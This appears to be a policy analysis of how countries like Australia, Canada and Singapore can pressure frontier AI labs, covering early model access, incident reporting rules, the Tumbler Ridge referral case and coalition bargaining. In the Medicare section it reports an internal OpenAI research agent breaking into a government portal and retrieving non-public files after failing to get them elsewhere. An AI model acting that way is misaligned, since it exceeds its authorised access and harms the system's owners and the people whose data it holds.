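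ASD got access to Mythos. Singapore's government did not have direct access when a minister, Tan Kiat How, spoke to parliament on May 5, according to ORF Middle East, a research institute. Tan warned against assuming that Singapore would always get new frontier models early. The following month, Singapore and Microsoft agreed to explore ways of testing such models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*).

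Usage doesn't explain the difference. Koh reports that Singapore ranks above Australia and second in the world for Claude use per person, at nearly six times the rate expected for its population. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, also led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. Australia had signed its memorandum days before Anthropic announced Mythos, and that may have helped. But ASD has shared intelligence with American agencies for decades as part of the Five Eyes alliance, which seems a more likely reason for a lab, or the White House, to trust it with a dangerous model.

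Anthropic doesn't fully control this access either. ORF Middle East reports that within weeks of the announcement, the White House blocked the company's plan to extend Mythos to about 120 organisations, citing national security and limited computing capacity. A small country could therefore win Anthropic's approval and still be refused access.

An agency with access can also report faults before general release, when the lab can still fix them for everyone. Nothing public shows whether ASD has done this with Mythos. Young and Yeo report that Singapore's October memorandum includes testing but no early access. Organisations in Singapore can apply to Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity work on the same terms as organisations elsewhere.

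## Australian and Canadian demands after incidents involving OpenAI

In February 2026, an 18-year-old whom OpenAI had banned from ChatGPT killed eight people in a small Canadian town. In June, one of OpenAI's own agents got into an Australian government website. In both cases, OpenAI had important information for weeks or months before it told the government. Ministers in both countries demanded changes, and the company made some of them.

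### The Medicare portal

The agent in the Australian case was an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the agent's task was to research government spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

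In November, the government tabled in Parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on those documents.

| Period | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had a record of it | June 19 – August 12 | 54 |
| From that record until OpenAI emailed the agency | August 12 – September 10 | 29 |
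| From the email until the Prime Minister's office knew | September 10 – 19 | 9 |
| From then until Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public | September 19 – 24 | 5 |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It then emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), and nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours.

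*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reported that Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and began considering whether anyone had committed a crime. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Albanese later called the direct implications minor.

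If Australian law had required OpenAI to report the breach within three days of discovering it, the government would have learned of it at least 26 days sooner. The law would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI had a record of the breach. A reporting rule therefore depends on how closely a lab monitors its own models, because a lab that monitors less will find fewer breaches to report.

### OpenAI's response

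OpenAI first replied that it had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information. On September 29 it published an apology admitting that it should have handled its response better, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

In early October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Parliament had created the committee in August, before the government knew about the breach. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that Kwon described additional monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model misuses the internet. He also said OpenAI would support a mandatory reporting framework in Australia. Anthropic backed mandatory disclosure too.

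The monitoring is the closest Australia has come to changing how a frontier model behaves. Strictly speaking, it changes the company's conduct, because a model that is monitored more closely may still try to get into a website it isn't authorized to access. But if the monitoring stops an agent from doing so, it protects websites in every country.

Australia deserves only part of the credit for it. OpenAI's models had also got into American government websites, and Anthropic disclosed comparable incidents outside Australia. A lab whose agents break into computer systems has strong reasons of its own to watch them, including possible lawsuits and the risk that the next agent does real damage.

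OpenAI gave up little by supporting a reporting law, because California's SB 53 already requires large labs to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, and the EU code of practice also sets reporting deadlines. But SB 53 covers a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, so the Medicare breach would probably not have counted. An Australian reporting law that covered incidents without injuries would go further than California's.

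### The committee's letter

On October 12, the committee sent Albanese its early advice. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give Australia's security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

An Australian government expert inside OpenAI might have learned of the Medicare breach in August, when the company's security team recorded it. If the expert had been free to tell the Australian government, this would have removed most of the 29-day delay. But Australia would find it hard to force an American company to accept such an expert, and the US government might well object to a foreign official seeing unreleased models.

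The condition on early access resembles the early testing that Abigail Bradshaw of the Australian Signals Directorate had suggested in September. It does not bind a lab that trains only in the United States.

### Six proposed duties

On November 10, Albanese announced the government's plans in a statement called *New Australian AI safety and security protections*. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists the six duties that frontier AI companies would have. Only some of these duties could affect what a model does.

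| Duty | What it could change |
|---|---|
| Keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment | Company conduct, apparently including the handling of unreleased models |
| Identify and manage serious risks from the company's models | Model behaviour, if managing a risk means retraining or filtering |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | Company conduct |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Company conduct, and behaviour if the lab fixes the faults found |
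| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Company conduct, much of which the leading labs have already adopted |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | Depends on the later rules |

The government has not yet introduced a bill to make the plan law, and the AI safety regulator that would enforce the duties does not exist. Under the plan, the regulator could impose "significant penalties", and the existing AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

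The duties resemble the safety chapter of the EU code of practice, so most of the leading labs could accept them with little extra work, and five of the six duties might have little effect at first. Independent evaluation could have the most effect, if Australian testers looked for faults that the labs and the Europeans had missed.

Australia would need skilled testers to do this, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the plan. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, warned that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, for example by attracting the computing used for training. Her argument is more persuasive for access to a model before release than for reporting and evaluation.

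Albanese had announced plans for an AI law in a July speech on data centre rules, before anyone in Canberra knew of the breach (Prime Minister of Australia, *AI in Australia's interests*). In *From Principles to Power Points*, the lawyers Mansour, Thomas and colleagues (2026) took the speech as a signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported at the time that the government expected to introduce the legislation in early 2027. In November the government was still planning for 2027. The breach therefore seems to have affected the bill's content more than its timing.

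### The rapid review

The government also released 18 recommendations from its rapid review on November 10 and accepted all of them, but some don't commit it to new rules. Under one, it will only "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including cases in which a model misbehaves. Under another, it will explore legal protection for developers who report incidents and near misses, because a company might otherwise keep quiet for fear that its report would be used as evidence against it.

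PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but called the company's later engagement constructive. It also criticised the government, whose procedures for cyber incidents suit malicious attacks and whose officials were slow to see that this incident raised wider questions. That helps explain why the Prime Minister's office did not hear about it for nine days.

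The reviewers recommended that Australia encourage frontier labs to set up research, training and safety work in the country "in order to maximise leverage". Officials evidently do not think that Australia's use of AI gives them enough influence. The reviewers also proposed seconding staff to the labs and working with a taskforce that OpenAI had set up for Australia, both of which would improve the flow of information.

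The reviewers' most unusual recommendation was to explore a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", for a company whose model does harm after the company failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. Several Australian experts had called for OpenAI's prosecution, but the company will not face criminal penalties over the breach. OpenAI has said the incident was unintentional, and intent is central to most hacking offences. Under the proposed offence, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted the model to break in.

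This offence could apply to harm done in Australia whether or not the company sold anything there, whereas a lab that dislikes the six duties might escape them by leaving the Australian market. No Australian had bought or used the agent that entered the Medicare portal in June, so it could still have got in if Australia had banned ChatGPT in May. Enforcing the offence against people in San Francisco would be difficult and would probably need American cooperation.

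The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". In the examples above, a fine also stops working once it exceeds what the lab would lose by leaving. Personal liability partly avoids that limit, since executives may care about a conviction even when the Australian market is worth little to their company. But personal liability could also lead executives to stay out of Australia and keep their engineers out too.

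### What the government has not decided

Several choices will determine whether the Australian law changes anything at a lab:

- The size of the penalties. The government has promised only that they will be significant.
- Which companies count. The government describes them as developers of the most advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), but it has set no threshold.
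- What a company must report, and how fast. The Home Affairs Minister, Tony Burke, wants reports to occur "immediately", as White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, reported. A law needs a deadline in hours or days, and a definition of when the clock starts.
- Whether evaluators can test models before release, and whether a lab must fix what they find.
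- The date of the bill, beyond some time in 2027.

Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have breached the new rules. That depends on whether the duties cover models that a company has never sold or released. If they apply only to models on sale in Australia, the law would not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. The wording about "all stages of development" suggests that the government wants to include unreleased models.

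The joint committee finished its work later in November and made more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the committee endorsed a safety regulator and asked for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. It also proposed a system for paying creators when companies train on their work, with penalties for companies that don't comply. The government has yet to decide what to do with the recommendations, and the copyright proposal may matter most to the labs. If the final law makes training in Australia more expensive, they will have less reason to build there, and Australia will lose some of the leverage that the rapid review wanted.

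### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. The attacker also died.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported later that month that OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's conversations about gun violence in June 2025, and that the company had banned the account. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI decided not to because the conversations did not meet its standard for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police after the shooting.

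The day after the attack, OpenAI staff met British Columbia government officials to discuss opening a Canadian office, according to the province. They did not mention the account. Both sides had arranged the meeting weeks earlier, so OpenAI may not yet have connected the account to the attack. Still, the meeting shows that a planned office does little for a government if nobody at the company shares what it knows.

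Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, where its representatives met several ministers on February 24. Solomon was disappointed that they had brought no substantial new safety measures. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, said that if changes did not come very quickly, the government would make them itself.

Two days later, OpenAI wrote to Solomon with a list of changes:

- Reviewers could refer a user to the police even if the user had not mentioned a target, a means and a time for the violence.
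- Experts in mental health and behaviour would help to assess difficult cases.
- Canadian police would get a direct contact at the company.
- OpenAI would get better at catching banned users who came back. The attacker had opened a second account.

OpenAI also said it would have referred the June 2025 account to the police under the new rules. In March, Altman spoke to Solomon and to the premier of British Columbia, David Eby. He agreed to apologise to the town and did so in April. According to Solomon, Altman also agreed to involve Canadian experts in reviewing high-risk cases from Canada.

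### How far the referral rules reach

These are changes in company conduct. ChatGPT can give the same answer to a question about guns as before, even if the people who review flagged conversations respond differently to what they see. Users might never notice the change unless police visited them.

The direct contact and the Canadian experts are for Canada only. The looser criteria appear to apply everywhere, since OpenAI described them as a change to its general procedure and did not limit them to Canadian users. It could easily have limited them, but after admitting that its old standard had let this case through, it would have found it very hard to defend keeping that standard for Americans or Australians. In the formula above, a local version would have had a low running cost but a potentially extreme cost after another attack.

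Lower thresholds for referring users to the police also carry risks. Suppose ten million Canadians use ChatGPT and OpenAI refers one in 50,000 of them, or 200 people, to the police each year. If one of them is planning an attack, the police have to find that person among 199 others, some of whom were writing fiction or going through a bad time. People who fear a visit from the police may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and then nobody would see the warning signs. In countries where the police jail critics of the government, a lower threshold could do serious harm, so a company applying one worldwide has to judge which police forces it can trust.

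Canada had no law that required OpenAI to report the account. Two bills that might have led to related rules, one on AI and one on online harms, had died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. After the shooting, ministers considered covering chatbots in new online harms legislation, and Eby wanted a national standard for when companies must report a threat. OpenAI changed its rules before Parliament had voted on any of these proposals, so the promises in its letter were voluntary and the company could withdraw them.

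### Why OpenAI made the changes

The table gives the most likely explanation for each concession. All of them are changes in company conduct.

| Concession | Reach | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Apologies to Australia and to Tumbler Ridge | Local | Publicity |
| Extra monitoring during training | Worldwide | Incidents in several countries and OpenAI's own risk |
| Support for a reporting law in Australia | Australia | Legal risk, and similar duties in California and the EU |
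| Looser criteria for telling the police | Apparently worldwide | Publicity, the threat of a law, and the risk of lawsuits |
| Direct contact for Canadian police | Canada | Pressure from ministers |

Customer leverage explains little here. Canadian ministers publicly threatened a new law, rather than a refusal to buy or a ban on ChatGPT. OpenAI had no particular reason to expect Canadians or Australians to cancel their subscriptions in large numbers. Heavy use may have mattered indirectly, because a country where millions of people use ChatGPT is more likely to have an incident involving it, and more voters will care when it does.

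The effect of publicity is harder to separate from that of government pressure, but the dates in Canada help a little. The newspaper report had been out for several days when OpenAI's staff arrived in Ottawa, and they still brought nothing that satisfied the ministers. The letter followed within two days of Fraser's threat. This suggests that the ministers got something that bad press alone had not, or at least got it sooner. But OpenAI had been revising its referral procedure in the months before, so some of what it offered was probably already in progress.

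Legal risk at home also pushed OpenAI in the same direction. Families from Tumbler Ridge sued the company, and in April Florida's attorney general opened an investigation into ChatGPT's possible role in a shooting at a university there. These came after the February letter, so they can't have caused it, but OpenAI's lawyers could have seen such cases coming. The lawsuits and the investigation also make the company less likely to return to its old standard, whatever Canada does.

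Australia has so far got less from OpenAI than Canada did, partly because far less harm had occurred and partly because it is asking for something more lasting. OpenAI told reporters it would work with the government to draft the law. This gives the company a chance to argue for a narrow definition of an incident, or for a deadline that starts only when its investigation ends. Under a rule like that, OpenAI could have sent the same email on the same day in September and complied with the law.

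## Pooling demand with other countries and keeping other suppliers

Australia is drafting its AI law for a market that any of the leading labs could do without. It could strengthen its position by joining with other countries to make the same demands, since a lab would lose more by refusing all of them. Having a better alternative to a lab's models would also help, because Australians would then lose less if the lab refused or left.

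### What ten countries add up to

Anthropic's sample of Claude.ai conversations from August 2025 includes conversation counts for ten countries that might act together. The 208,200 American conversations made up 21.6% of the total, so we can calculate each country's share from its count.

| Country or group | Share of Claude.ai use, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 3.7% |
| Canada | 2.1% |
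| Australia | 1.9% |
| Israel | 1.1% |
| Sweden, Denmark and Norway | 0.9% |
| Singapore | 0.6% |
| Switzerland | 0.4% |
| New Zealand | 0.4% |
| **All ten** | **11.1%** |
| EU (13 of 27 members) | 10.3% |
| United States | 21.6% |

Finland and Iceland are not in the published rankings, but they would add only about 0.2 points. The EU figure has a larger gap because it leaves out 14 members with about 110 million people. If they use Claude at one to two times the world average, the EU's total would be roughly 12% to 13%. Sweden and Denmark count in both groups.

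The ten countries therefore use Claude nearly as much as the whole EU, though they have well under half its population. Together with the 13 EU members, they would account for 20.7% of Claude use, almost as much as the United States.

These figures are more than a year old and leave out businesses that connect their own software to Claude. Anthropic found that use was about as concentrated across countries in November 2025 as in August. But the indexes for South Korea and Israel had fallen by November, and using the November values for the six countries that have them lowers the group's total to about 10%. Tarre (2026), in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*, reported in July that Australia's index had since risen above six.

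In the August sample, the group's share of use was 5.7 times Australia's. If the other members' use is worth as much per unit to Anthropic as Australia's, leaving all ten countries would cost it about $2 billion a year, compared with $350 million for leaving Australia alone. In the fourth example in the table of demands, the lab left Australia because complying would have cost $408 million, but it would not leave all ten countries to save that amount.

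A group could also overcome the lab's refusal in the third example, where complying cost $108 million and the expected penalty was $60 million. If all ten countries enforced the same election rule, with penalties proportional to their use, the expected penalty would be about $340 million. The lab would comply as long as one filter could serve the whole group and the precedent cost did not rise much. It would probably still limit the change to those ten countries, because the other 89% of its users had not asked for the rule.

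### Proposals for acting together

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) calls on Europe, Japan, South Korea and others to commit a fixed share of their public purchasing in fields such as telecommunications and robotics. Suppliers from each participating country could bid for contracts in the others. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, 200 times the public money on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". Most of this spending is unrelated to AI, but even a small part of it would give new suppliers reliable customers.

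The example to follow is Airbus, which had binding early orders and a company responsible for delivering the aircraft. Brookings contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association, little capital and no product that any single party was responsible for. Gaia-X never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

Brookings mainly wants to build up suppliers of industrial AI outside the United States and China. The same governments could use their contracts to influence frontier models. If ten health departments adopted one set of tests for advice on drug doses, a lab could qualify for ten contracts by passing it. World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so a test open to any supplier would be easier to defend than a preference for members' own companies.

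Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four options. A country can specialise in something the AI industry needs, align with the United States or China, share resources with other countries, or hedge by using suppliers from several places.

The Netherlands has the strongest specialism, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But if the Dutch government withheld those machines to change how a chatbot answers, it would hurt ASML and its customers long before it hurt an AI lab. The United Arab Emirates chose alignment and had capital and energy to offer in return. Sharing is the route closest to a customers' union, since Chatham House recommends that partners harmonise their purchasing standards and rules so they can bargain with suppliers together.

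In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht argues that governments should negotiate framework agreements with labs that cover the government's own purchases and set basic terms for local companies. Leicht wants these agreements to guard against three risks: a lab raising its prices or supplying a weaker model, a lab diverting scarce computing capacity to other customers, and a complete cutoff. In a separate essay, Leicht suggests that countries could offer assets such as industrial capacity, robotics, factory data or parts of the chip supply chain in exchange for access to models and computing. The essay advises them to negotiate early because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important.

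Countries could also build a model together. Brookings suggests starting with Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and industry. The members would decide how the model behaved, though this would not change ChatGPT or Claude. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still depend on American exports. Its robotics model is not due until around 2030. Leicht expects any attempt to reach the frontier outside the United States and China to fail. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, while the EU hopes to raise €30 billion for its gigafactories.

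| Proposal | What a lab would lose by refusing | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal purchasing | Public contracts in several countries | Suppliers outside the US and China |
| Specialising | Little directly, though its chip supply could suffer | Access |
| Aligning | Investment or energy, if the country has them to offer | Access |
| Sharing | Sales across a group of countries | Bargaining power, including over rules |
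| Hedging | Customers who are able to leave | Freedom to switch |
| Framework agreements | A national contract | Access on stable terms |
| Jointly built model | Customers, if the model is good enough | Control over the members' own model |

Most of these plans would secure access to models but include little about how the models should behave. The two aims can conflict, because a government that has spent months telling a lab how badly it needs guaranteed access can't then convincingly threaten to do without the model. It would do better to negotiate both at once, in a binding agreement that covers access, the behaviour it wants and the right to test for that behaviour.

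### Why a group might not hold together

If the group won a worldwide change to Claude, people in Brazil would get it too, even though their government had risked nothing. That gives each member a reason to let the others make the threats. Brookings would deal with free riding by giving members access to shared computing and purchasing only while they contribute. The group can exclude a country that doesn't contribute from a data centre, but not from a worldwide change to Claude.

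A lab can also deal with members one at a time. Anthropic signed separate memorandums with Australia, South Korea and Singapore within seven months of 2026. Those agreements don't prevent joint demands, but a government hoping for a new office or data centre may be reluctant to join them. Losing South Korea would be especially damaging because it accounts for a third of the group's use. Without it, the group's share falls to 7.4%.

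The members also want different things. They could probably agree that a chatbot should not make nude images of real people. Singapore and Denmark would find it harder to agree on what a chatbot may say about religion or politicians, as would Israel and Norway on what it should say about Gaza. The group's list of demands would be shorter than any member's own, and most of it would be uncontroversial enough that a lab might have agreed anyway.

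Washington has already used trade threats against Canada and Australia over technology laws. Brookings expects it might respond to a coalition by attaching conditions to exports of advanced chips, tightening cloud contracts or using security ties to discourage members. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains whose signatories include South Korea. Under the draft, signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a group of American allies.

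Ten countries are harder to punish than one, since tariffs on all of them would cost Americans more. But the group would demand no more than its most exposed member, probably Canada, dared to.

### Common rules and shared tests

Countries can cooperate with much less risk by making it cheaper for labs to comply. This requires only similar laws and a willingness to accept one another's test results, not a boycott.

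Australia and Britain are already moving in a similar direction. Eight days after Australia announced its six proposed duties for frontier labs, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Several concern measures that are also in the Australian plan, including mandatory incident reports, independent checks of safety claims and controls on models that a lab uses only internally. The committee also wants powers to stop a release and to obtain access to models.

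On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that developers should report incidents rapidly and that independent experts should check how labs manage risks, possibly from inside the labs, according to a transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Seven weeks earlier, an Australian parliamentary committee had also recommended placing experts inside labs. Burnham plans to promote these principles during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and a British committee is gathering evidence for a global convention.

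None of this is law yet, so the two countries could still choose the same reporting form, deadline and definition of an incident. A lab would then need only one procedure for both. If Canada and New Zealand copied the wording, they would add almost nothing to the cost.

Sharing tests would save more. Suppose an evaluation costs a lab $3 million in staff time and delay. Separate evaluations for ten countries would cost $30 million. If the countries accepted one main evaluation and each added a $500,000 test for local languages and laws, the total would be $8 million.

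Regulators already do something similar for medical devices. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer's quality system can serve authorities in Australia, Canada, Brazil, Japan and the United States. Each authority still makes its own decision about the product.

National AI safety institutes also formed an international network in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, Singapore and South Korea among its first members. In one joint exercise, they tested two models in ten languages, including Korean and Malay, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Both models were available to download, so the institutes did not need a lab's permission.

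They do need permission to test an unreleased frontier model. Even Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the strongest in the world, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. If Australia accepted British results today, it would be relying on tests that a company could decline. At least one country in the group needs a legal right of access before the others can safely rely on its work.

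If governments share one evaluation and the British testers miss a fault, nine other governments will miss it too. The institutes could reduce this risk by dividing up the work. Singapore could test models in Malay and Tamil, for example, while Britain concentrated on cyberattacks. They would probably find more faults this way than if ten small teams ran the same tests.

### Whether a country could switch

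A rival American lab is the easiest replacement for a model that a government no longer wants. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are close enough in ability that most users could switch between them without losing much. This makes a threat to leave one lab believable, but switching doesn't help if all the labs refuse the same demand or the US government cuts off supply. The order that blocked Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 applied only to foreigners. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A similar order could cover every American lab.

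Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, protect a country better against a cutoff. The best ones are Chinese and are some months behind the leading American models. That gap hardly matters for letters, summaries and simple questions, but it matters much more for finding security flaws, where an attacker may have the newer model.

A government that runs an open-weight model can retrain it, write its instructions and keep using the same version for as long as it likes. No closed model gives a customer that much control over its behaviour. But the government has to pay for the computers and staff, and Leicht points out that Chinese companies could stop releasing their best models once other countries depend on them. Security agencies may also reject a Chinese model for use in hospitals or power grids, whatever it costs.

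A threat to switch to downloadable models is also less believable when the dispute is about safety, because users can remove those models' safeguards. A minister who wants chatbots to refuse to make nude images can hardly threaten to move the country to models that anyone can alter to make such images. The threat is more believable in a dispute over price, language or data, or when the government needs a model only for its own offices.

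Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are politically easier choices. Leicht treats such companies as a fallback that several allies might jointly keep in business, and warns governments against forcing their own economies to use weaker models in the meantime.

The cost of switching often determines whether a threat to leave a lab is believable. Suppose a health department would pay $3 million to move its chatbot to another model and retest it, and would lose $1 million a year because the new model was slightly worse. Over a four-year contract, switching would cost $7 million. If the change it wants from the lab is worth $2 million a year, or $8 million over the contract, the department has good reason to leave when the lab refuses. If it has built its software around that lab's tools, so that moving costs $6 million instead of $3 million, switching would cost $10 million and the department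 would be better off staying.

These costs can build up without anyone deciding to depend on one supplier. Chatham House describes how data formats, software connections and staff training gradually tie customers to a company, and recommends that governments require systems to work with several suppliers. A department could go further and run a tenth of its service on a second model all year. This would cost more than using one supplier, but both the department and the lab would know that the replacement worked.
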